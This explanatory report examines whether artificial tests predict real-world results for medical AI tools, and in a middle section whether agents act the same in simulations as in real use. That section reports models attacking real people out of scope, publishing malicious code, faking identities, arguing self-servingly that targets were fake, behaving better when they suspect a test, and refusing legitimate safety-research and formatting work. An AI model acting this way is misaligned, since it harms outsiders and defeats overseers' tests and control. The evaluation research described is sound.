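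Even more accuracy was lost after a relevant condition had come up in the conversation. This happened in about 69% of conversations, averaged across the three models, but no more than 34.5% of final answers included a relevant condition, so about half of the useful conversations did not lead to a correct answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. The conditions that users listed were correct 39% of the time, little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

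### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

The researchers also gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. An exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so it can't show that a user will leave some of them out.

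Simulated patients reproduced part of the drop in naming conditions, but they were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. They should have done better, because they had to hold a conversation. When choosing a response was ten percentage points easier for them in one scenario than in another, it was only two or three points easier for people, compared with about ten if they had been a good guide. For naming conditions, the difficulty of a scenario for simulated patients was unrelated to its difficulty for people.

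The simulated patients were also too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one, while real people varied far more. This is probably because a language model playing a patient has learned from much the same medical writing as the model giving advice. It can recognise the right diagnosis among several suggestions, and it may mention a stiff neck because medical texts treat it as important, while a frightened student may do neither.

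Nobody in the experiment was ill, so real use could go better or worse. A person with a real headache can answer questions that a script doesn't cover and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may be in too much pain to do so. All three models came out in the first half of 2024, so they were old by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Newer chatbots may ask better questions, though Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether better models would mean better results for users. The percentages shouldn't be applied to current products, but they are a good reason to test those products with people.

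Such a test can be quick and inexpensive. The Oxford team collected its data in under eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. The study needed approval from a university ethics committee, but it didn't need patient records or a hospital.

### AMIE with patients in Boston

Google's AMIE is designed to avoid some of the problems in the Oxford conversations. It asks questions in stages, then summarises what the patient has told it and invites corrections before it suggests diagnoses. In the Boston pilot, it also sent its suggestions to the patient's doctor, so patients did not have to choose among them alone.

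AMIE had matched doctors in tests with actors. To check whether it also did so with real patients, Brodeur and colleagues asked physicians to rate its diagnoses and treatment plans against those of the clinic's own staff, without telling them which were which. The raters found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they found the clinic's plans more practical and better value for money. The tests with actors had therefore predicted AMIE's diagnostic ability fairly well.

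However, the comparison may overstate AMIE's accuracy. The clinic's staff could read AMIE's list of suggested diagnoses before they saw the patient, so their own diagnoses were not independent of it. In 52 of the 98 cases, no laboratory test or scan confirmed the final diagnosis, and AMIE's answers tended to match the final diagnosis more often in those cases. Some of that agreement could come from doctors adopting AMIE's suggestions.

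The patients were also not typical of the clinic. It scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, but only 140 eligible people agreed to take part, and they tended to be younger than its usual patients. Two of them had to leave the study partway through the conversation because it turned to topics the study excluded, a pregnancy and a mental health problem. They wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit in their records, which an actor with a script would be unlikely to do.

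### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool sends a clinical officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. GPT-4o was also one of the three models in the Oxford experiment, but at Penda a trained person supplies the information and the tool comments without being asked.

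Penda's staff first audited 100 responses from an early version of the tool, rated 85 of them good or outstanding and found none harmful. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) then compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The research team, from Penda and OpenAI, calculated that the tool could prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year. But patients were not clearly healthier. When Penda called them afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance.

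The randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues followed between April and July 2025, and assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. It confirmed the improvement in what officers recorded. Those with AI Consult had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed at about the same rate in both groups. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

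The earlier studies correctly predicted better notes, but better notes did not lead to a large improvement in health. This was partly because treatment rarely failed in either group, which left little room for improvement. Penda's clinics already audited their work regularly, which probably left even less. Clinical officers also often ignored the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, but the officers followed only 195 in full and disregarded 232.

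The trial could also have missed some benefits, because it followed patients for only 14 days. A clinical officer named Njeri told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), that the tool had helped her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. If she had missed it, the child might have seemed well two weeks later. One case isn't enough to tell how often the tool helps, but a tool could be useful in this way and still have little effect on the trial's main result.

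Korom's team also had a language model, GPT-4.1, grade the visits. Its grades showed 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while the doctors' grades showed 13% fewer. If the team had relied on automatic grading to save time, it would have reported a much larger benefit.

### What Microsoft's 83% leaves open

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has done extremely well in simulation, but Microsoft has not yet published any results with patients. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the system's latest scores in October, alongside a paper in *Science*. The main test used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which introduced the test, a doctor or AI system starts with a short summary and must ask for everything else. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, holds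 the case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Generalist physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

The doctors' scores depend heavily on the rules of the test. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticised an earlier version of the study in which 21 doctors worked without textbooks or colleagues and scored 20%. Allowing references in the new study raised the doctors' score by 14 points. But the doctors still worked alone, and a hospital would normally send a case this hard to specialists. Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap a team of specialists would close.

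The gatekeeper is also a much better source of information than most patients, who may misunderstand a question, forget when the pain started or hide how much they drink. The Oxford results suggest that this difference could matter a great deal if patients talk to the system directly, and much less if a doctor enters the findings.

The hard cases are also unusual because each describes a serious or puzzling illness that doctors eventually identified. Most people who see a doctor with a headache have nothing dangerous. A system that suspects a rare disease every time would do well on the journal's cases but would send many healthy people for needless scans. The emergency cases are a better check on this, but they can't show how often the system would go wrong in a particular hospital. To estimate that, researchers would also have to know how often each kind of case comes in there, just as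 engineers who test cars in simulated traffic have to know how often each situation occurs on real roads.

Microsoft plans to study the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that tested AMIE. EconoTimes reports that researchers will compare the system's assessments with doctors' independent evaluations. This should avoid the main weakness of the AMIE comparison if the doctors can't see the system's answers. Microsoft has not said when the study will start.

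### Sepsis alerts and eye screening

Two older systems failed in ways that tests on stored data had not revealed. The first was a model from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had access to it. Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reported a score of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the usual threshold, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

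A later study from the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), suggests why scores on records can mislead. Epic's model scored 0.87 on predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.53 on predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from data recorded after doctors had begun to suspect an infection, when an alert was least useful. Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first.

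Google's tool for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, matched specialists on stored photographs but ran into problems in Thai clinics. Beede and colleagues studied its use in 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to read, often because nurses had taken them in rooms they could not darken. The rules then required a referral to a specialist, even if the eye looked healthy to the nurse, and some patients would have had to miss work to make the trip. Slow internet connections also caused delays.

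The researchers changed the rules so that a specialist could review the rejected photographs first. A later study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022), found that the system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for specialists who read the same patients' photographs. Tests on stored photographs had therefore predicted well how accurately the system would read clear pictures, but not how many clear pictures a busy clinic would produce.

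### When artificial tests were right or too gloomy

Tests on written cases have sometimes predicted how a model would do with real hospital records. An OpenAI model that had beaten doctors on written cases also beat them on emergency department records. It found the right or nearly right diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) calls this a real-world test, but the model only read records and did not affect anyone's care. The result is good evidence that the model can diagnose from untidy notes, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if patients typed in their own symptoms.

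Breast screening offers stronger evidence, because a large randomised trial in Sweden followed the tests on old scans. In those tests, the software was about as accurate as an average radiologist. The trial then assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without it. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read (Hernström et al., 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*). If anything, the earlier tests were too pessimistic, because they compared the software with radiologists and didn't measure how well the two work together. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate doesn't prove that more women will survive.

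The format of a test can also make a system look worse than it is, as the lettered answers in the Mount Sinai exam may have done. In the replication, this effect varied from case to case, so testers can't correct for it by adding the same number of points to every score.

### A comparison from office work

Similar gaps appear outside medicine. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Its November 2026 report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on these tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

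Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but on research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Benchmark questions usually have one known correct answer, so they rarely test whether a model can decide what is worth reporting. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is another reason to be careful about letting models grade tests. Epoch is a single organisation with unusual work, so another employer might find a smaller gap or a different ranking.

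### What makes the predictions fail

The largest failures happened when the test supplied information that users or staff would have to supply in practice. The Oxford models had complete scenarios, Google's eye tool had clear photographs, and Epic's model had data that existed only because doctors were already worried. By contrast, a trained technician takes breast scans in a standard way, so the software receives much the same kind of image in a test as in a clinic. A technical change can still cause problems, as it did for the kidney-scan model.

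Predictions also fail when someone has to act on the output. A benchmark counts a correct answer as a success, but a patient benefits only if someone notices the answer, believes it and acts on it. The Oxford users got only about half the benefit of the chatbots' correct suggestions for this reason, and Penda's clinical officers disregarded almost a quarter of the red warnings. Radiologists in a screening programme have a fixed procedure for responding to the software, so correct output is less likely to go unused.

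The further a measured result is from the outcome that matters, the less well it predicts that outcome. A tool in Nairobi improved notes without clearly reducing treatment failures, and one in England sped up X-ray reports without leading to earlier cancer diagnoses. Both tools did what they were built to do, but patients' health also depended on things the tools could not change.

A chatbot that advises the public is especially hard to judge from artificial tests because an untrained person has to describe the problem, pick out the right advice and act on it, often with nobody else checking. An exam can still rule out a chatbot that doesn't know enough medicine, since a model that gets the answer wrong with all the facts is unlikely to do better with only some of them. A chatbot that scores well should be tested with users before anyone treats its score as evidence of safety. AI agents pose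 a further problem, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

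## Do agents behave the same in simulated tests as in the world?

Agents do not reliably behave the same in simulated tests as in the world. A simulated test can make an agent look more dangerous than it would be in use, because the model thinks nothing is at stake, or safer, because it suspects it is being tested. Claude Mythos 5 was the model behind most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July incident. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of such behaviour, but two simulations built afterwards produced it in 60% and 82% of runs, compared with about 20% in the incident itself. Newer models do better in the same simulations, but they also suspect more often that they are being tested, and nobody yet knows how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

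### Two kinds of suspicion

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* contrasts tests of what a model can do with tests of whether it will misbehave. The second kind is harder to trust because a model's behavior can depend on how it interprets the situation.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish simulation awareness, where a model suspects that the computers or people it is dealing with are fake, from evaluation awareness, where it suspects that someone is testing its conduct. A test overstates the danger if simulation awareness leads the model to do things it would never do to a real person, and understates the danger if evaluation awareness leads it to behave better than usual. An agent in a hacking exercise can easily have only simulation awareness, since it has good reason to think the target network is fake but may not suspect that anyone is judging its ethics.

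Models sometimes suspect they are in a simulation during real work too. OpenAI reported simulation awareness at a rate of 0.76% in its internal use of its models. A model that behaves badly whenever it thinks its surroundings are fake would sometimes behave badly in real work. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count harmful actions in a simulation as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real.

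### Replaying AISI's incident

A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the software that runs the agent periodically replaces the record with a summary. AISI's researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator generated the replies from websites and people, so none of the model's actions reached the internet. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether the attack would hurt anyone.

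After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked, including in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued an attack that they said would do real harm. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether anyone would be hurt, only Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models clearly contradicted themselves. Even so, asking a model which actions would be wrong is a poor substitute for watching it work, since Mythos 5 could have passed a written test on this situation.

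Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. The most common was that the maintainer must be a bot because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 also made the circular argument that the exercise must have a solution, so the person blocking the only remaining route must be part of the exercise.

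Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers think its training may have favoured reasoning that helps to finish a task, whether or not it is sound. They call this a hypothesis because they had no access to the training details.

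### Editing the evidence

Anthropic had already run similar experiments on its own incidents, which it reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The most thorough experiments concern the case in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. To check whether the model could recognise the real internet, the researchers first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1% of them.

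The researchers then edited what the model had read shortly before it committed to publishing the package, and reran it from that point. When they added signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking security certificates, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead with publishing in about 45% of reruns whether the evidence pointed to a real system, a fake one or neither.

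A single line stating that the machine was live on the public internet had much more effect. After reading it, the model never tried to publish the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

This seems to conflict with AISI's result, where 16 additions to a summary did not stop the same model. Timing may explain part of the difference. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. The model read AISI's additions at the start of a run of up to 50 turns, so it had plenty of time to return to its old plan.

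Models responded to different evidence. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, kept engaging with the company's systems in about two-thirds of reruns, whether or not the researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, and the remaining activity was mostly harmless reading. A direct message from the operator cut it to zero. A simulation could be a fair guide to a model like this, because its behaviour depended on whether it had permission, not on whether the target was real, but the permissions in the test would have to be as clear or as vague as those in a real task.

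A single run on real systems can also mislead. In one run, Anthropic's unreleased research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. When researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns.

Mythos 5's answers also changed with its audience. When researchers asked whether it might be doing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers. That rose to 27% when they described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. The difference is modest, but it is another reason not to rely on a model's own account of what it believes.

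All these reruns start partway through a record that may already contain bad behaviour, which the model may simply continue. Researchers can use them to help explain why an attack continued, but not to estimate how often a model would start one.

### Building a replica

Both organisations built complete simulated exercises to measure how often models start an attack. Anthropic's had no solution within the rules. AISI wrote 100 scenarios, each with a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to break into it. In both, a second model simulated the websites, tools and people.

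| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not included |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not included |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not included |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not included |

Mythos 5 did worst by a wide margin in both organisations' tests. The two results are not fully independent, because both organisations used versions of Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic developed. Their percentages also differ enormously for the two newer models that both tested, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity. Anthropic's simulator also tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

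These percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models within one test than for predicting how often a model will attack someone. Anthropic doesn't know how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear permissions, and it is wary of using its results even to rank the models exactly.

The main doubt is about what the models believed. In every run with severe harm, the model had written that something in the setting was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The same kind of conclusion was correct in the replica but wrong in the July incident, where it put real people at risk. A language model had written the supposed humans' messages in the replica, and if they sounded like it, the tested model had a fair reason to think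 they were fake. The replica therefore can't show whether a model would stop if the people were real or would call them fake anyway.

This problem is worst for GPT-6 Astra, which said in 89% of AISI's runs that its tool results were made up. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main replay results for this reason. Its 32% figure may overstate what it would do on the real internet, though the attacks still went beyond what it had been told to do.

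A low score can also be misleading. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reasons it gave were practical obstacles rather than the harm it might do, so it might try if attacking were easier. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is more reassuring if those were their actual reasons.

Anthropic has since added impossible hacking exercises like these to its pre-release checks, and is working on tests that run for thousands of turns or involve several agents. Once testers know about a failure, they can usually build a simulation that reproduces it. Thinking of the right simulation beforehand is much harder, and Anthropic describes that as an unsolved problem.

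### Better training or better recognition?

Newer Anthropic models may attack less because training has made them more careful, or because they are better at recognising when their conduct is being tested. Both could be true. Greater care should carry over to real work, but models that hold back only because they recognise a test could still attack when they see no sign of one.

AISI found some evidence that models recognize tests. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test, but the newer Anthropic models did this much more often. In the records of the earlier replays, the researchers found that models that suspected a test generally didn't attack.

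The trend has continued in Anthropic's own audits. The company looked for internal signs that a model was treating a situation as a test and that this had influenced one of its choices. It found them in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to a blog post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust the audit's results.

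The best evidence for training comes from an experiment in which Anthropic finished training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 in two ways. One version had more exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and stopping. Anthropic then scored the models for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The half-trained model had a median score of 6. The version with the extra exercises improved to 2, while the released Mythos 5 improved only to 4.

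Anthropic had left some of these exercises out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy and partly because staff found the version without them more usable. It now considers that a mistake. The experiment shows that training can change the behaviour, since both versions had the same starting point. But Anthropic measured the change in simulations, so it can't rule out that the extra exercises also made the model better at recognising simulations.

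The two organisations disagree less about the cause than XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) suggests. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they can't rule out recognition as the explanation for the improvement, and Anthropic's September assessment offers training as a hypothesis.

Researchers could separate the explanations by running the same exercise in more and less convincing versions. If a newer model attacks just as rarely in the more convincing version, where it has little reason to suspect a test, better training is the more likely cause. Comparing runs in which the model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't isn't enough, because an alarming scenario may both make the model suspicious and discourage it from attacking.

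Anthropic could also repeat its training experiment and measure how often each version recognises tests. If both recognise them equally often but one attacks less, recognition can't explain the difference. The most direct evidence would come from monitoring how new models behave when real tasks turn out to be impossible. But serious failures are probably rare in ordinary work, so monitoring could require a very large number of tasks, and it would reveal some failures only as they happened.

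### Tests made from real work

Another approach is to make simulations that models can't tell from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes one attempt. The tested model worked as a coding assistant inside a simulated AI company, where it had chances to sabotage safety research. In earlier simulations, the model running the test had often invented suspiciously convenient tools. AISI instead copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

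The team then compared its simulations with records of real sessions in which AISI staff had used Claude Code. A language model summarised the task in each session, and the simulator ran the task again from the summary. The team gave the tested models pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. Most models did slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

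That is a good result for ordinary coding tasks, but the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios. They often explained that the task was unusually sensitive, which copying real tools more closely would not change. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might be just as suspicious of such a task in real work, in which case the test would still be representative. This argument depends on companies actually giving their models tasks like these.

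The team found no sabotage by any of the four models. A model might still sabotage research if it were confident that nobody would notice. The scenarios also covered only a small part of what a research assistant does. When a model voiced suspicion, the simulator could go back and try a different approach, so the finished records may look more convincing than a first attempt would.

A little evidence suggests that behaviour in these simulations matched behaviour outside them. In the simulations, Sonnet 4.5 and the preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they objected to. Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help AISI's staff with their real work while they were preparing the study, once when they asked it to format the descriptions of the test scenarios. Two anecdotes can't establish how well the simulations predict real behaviour, but few other studies offer any direct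 comparison.

The real sessions all came from one organisation using one model, Sonnet 4.5, and the models that judged them are now old. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* updates the method for more recent models. The method will probably need further updates, because GPT-6 Astra often concluded that its tool results were fake in AISI's other simulations.

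Testers can also take a real past conversation, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write its own. Everything the new model reads is then genuine, apart from details removed for privacy. OpenAI has worked on a related method that simulates its staff's use of its coding agent, Codex, to forecast misbehaviour.

Testing a new model on old conversations works best for a single reply. If an agent opens a different file from the one its predecessor opened, the record doesn't show what happens next, and a simulator has to generate the rest. Old conversations also cover only tasks people gave to older models, so they may contain nothing like the impossible exercise that led Mythos 5 to attack a stranger. Privacy rules restrict who may read users' conversations, so outside testers may have to rely on records of their own work, as AISI did.

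## When does a slow trial cost more safety than it buys?

A slow trial makes people less safe overall when the delay lets more injuries happen than the trial prevents. Delay does harm in four ways: people go without a product that would have protected them, developers release flaws that a quicker trial would have caught, results describe models that companies have already replaced, and people use untested tools in the meantime. In the invented example below, a three-month pilot is worth running only if approval and the pilot together take less than about 7.3 months. That limit falls below two months if a serious flaw is unlikely, and rises to about six years if nobody could recall the product after release.

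### Lost benefits and late discoveries

Crashes killed 39,345 people on American roads in 2024, about 108 a day, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo staff. Delaying one company's test by a month adds only the deaths its cars would have prevented on the miles they would have driven. At the national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would have died over the 271 million driverless miles Waymo had covered by June 2026. Nearly all the benefit would come later, from a much larger fleet, so a delay does serious harm mainly if it also holds back that expansion.

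In medicine, the loss from waiting for a trial depends on whether the tool works. At the detection rates in Sweden's randomised trial of AI breast screening, a programme that screens 10,000 women a month would find about 14 more cancers for each month sooner it started using AI, though some of those cancers might never have caused harm. English hospitals that waited for software that reorders X-ray queues probably lost much less, since the software did not clearly lead to earlier cancer diagnoses. Nobody could have been sure of either result before the trials.

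Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives in the United States between 1975 and 2017, and that inflating airbags had killed 320 people by the start of 2009. Some early designs were dangerous to people sitting in the wrong position, and manufacturers later changed them. Waiting until airbags were harmless would have led to far more deaths than it prevented, but finding that fault sooner could have saved some of the 320.

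A longer trial doesn't always find more. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a robotaxi that ran into the back of a long, jointed bus because its software was tracking only the front half. A few test cars could have exposed that fault. In another case, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network and many robotaxis stopped at once. That can only happen to a large fleet, so another year of testing with five cars would have done little to reveal the problem.

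Late discovery is most likely when a developer may choose between a slow trial and none, as OpenAI could with ChatGPT Health.

### Evidence about models already replaced

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The first randomised evaluations of how such models affect clinical reasoning appeared about two years later, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026). The study covers 11,628 papers on generative language models in medicine, only 84 of which were randomised trials. Among the 58 trials that named a model in the title or abstract, the median trial tested one released 21 months earlier. For preprints, which researchers post before peer review, the median was three months.

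Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the length of trials. About 62% of the randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, and trials of families still in development were no further behind than other kinds of study. But that comparison rests on 22 trials. It also seems to count from each family's latest release, so a trial that used the first version of GPT-4 could look as current as one that used the last. Half the trials didn't report enough detail to identify the version. Slow trials could therefore account for more of the gap than the analysis suggests.

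Still, researchers sometimes choose old models when nothing forces them to. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, found three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 whose newest models were 455 to 722 days old.

Faster peer review would solve only part of the problem. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models in medicine and other fields. Of the publications from 2026 whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor's release. Of the journal articles published after a successor's release, 80.6% had also reached the journal after that release. The time before submission includes planning, data collection, writing and sometimes a rejection by another journal, and Gabashvili's data can't show how much of it researchers spent waiting for approval.

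An old result can still be useful. The Oxford finding that people leave out important symptoms will probably still hold after the chatbots in that study are replaced, because it is partly about people. A measured error rate is less likely to last, partly because models reported under one name can change over time (Johnson, Leung and Chan, 2026, *Authors’ Reply*).

### Untested tools in daily use

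In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 34% of American adults said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter said they used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15%, or roughly 40 million people if the survey is representative, said they used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. The two groups overlap.

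Many then relied on the chatbot alone. A poll in February and March by the health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later consulted a doctor or other provider, but only 42% of those who had asked about their mental health did. About one in five users said a major reason for turning to AI was that they couldn't afford a provider, and almost as many had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

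These figures don't show how many people chatbots harm. Someone who stayed at home may not have needed a doctor, and someone who couldn't afford one may have been better off with a chatbot than with nothing. It also isn't very reassuring that 95% of the users in the Pew survey found the information at least somewhat helpful, because someone a chatbot had wrongly reassured might say the same.

The surveys show that a slow trial keeps people away only from the product under test. If that product is safer than the general chatbots people already use, each month of delay leaves them with the less safe option.

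### A worked example

Suppose a company has built a tool that warns people about dangerous combinations of medicines. It would have 1 million users and prevent 300 injuries a year, or 25 a month. There is a 20% chance that it has a flaw that would injure one user in 1,000 each year, such as telling some people to stop a medicine they need. The company can release the tool now or first run a three-month pilot with 10,000 users.

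If the flaw exists, the pilot should cause an average of 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.25 = 2.5 injuries. The chance of seeing at least one is

1 − e^(−2.5) ≈ 92%

After release, the same flaw would injure 1,000 people in a year. The pilot therefore avoids 0.20 × 0.92 × 1,000, or about 184 expected injuries. Subtracting the 0.5 injuries that the pilot itself would cause on average leaves about 183. Each month of delay forgoes 25 prevented injuries, so the break-even point is

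183 ÷ 25 ≈ 7.3 months

This assumes that a flaw the pilot misses would keep injuring people for a year after release, and that the company would fix a flaw at once if the pilot found it. It also assumes that one injury is enough to reveal the flaw. But people who take several medicines are often ill anyway, so a single injury among 10,000 of them might look like bad luck. The company might need a comparison group or more users to notice the pattern.

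Changing one assumption at a time can move the limit a long way:

| What changes | Expected injuries the pilot avoids | Injuries per month of delay | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 183 | 25 | 7.3 months |
| The chance of a flaw is 5% | 46 | 25 | 1.8 months |
| Monitoring after release would catch the flaw in three months | 45 | 25 | 1.8 months |
| Nobody can recall the tool, and the flaw lasts ten years | 1,835 | 25 | 73 months |
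| There is only a 50% chance that the tool prevents any injuries | 183 | 12.5 | 14.6 months |
| There is a 50% chance that the result won't apply to the version released | 91 | 25 | 3.7 months |
| Until release, people use an untested tool that injures 100 of them a year | 183 | 33.3 | 5.5 months |

If the chance of a flaw is 5%, the limit on delay is shorter than the pilot, so the pilot would not be worthwhile even if approval were instant. Good monitoring after release lowers that limit almost as much, because it leaves less harm for the pilot to prevent.

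A long delay makes sense when nobody can undo the release. If the tool were a model that anyone could download, the company couldn't fix the copies already in use. If those copies stayed in use for ten years, a flaw would injure 10,000 people, and a six-year delay could be worthwhile. Even with a 5% chance of a flaw, the longest worthwhile delay would be about 18 months. A leak of medical records is just as permanent, though it is harder to compare with injuries.

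The case for waiting is also stronger if the benefit is doubtful, because delaying a tool that doesn't help anyone does no harm. The trials in Kenya and England found little or no clear improvement in the outcomes that mattered most, yet developers usually count the injuries a tool would prevent as certain.

The 7.3-month limit would be hard to meet in many hospitals. Small trials of hospital prediction tools averaged about ten months, not counting approval. In the UK, the two national approvals and a three-month pilot could leave only about a month of the limit. The English chest-imaging networks needed at least two months after signing the contract to put a tool into use.

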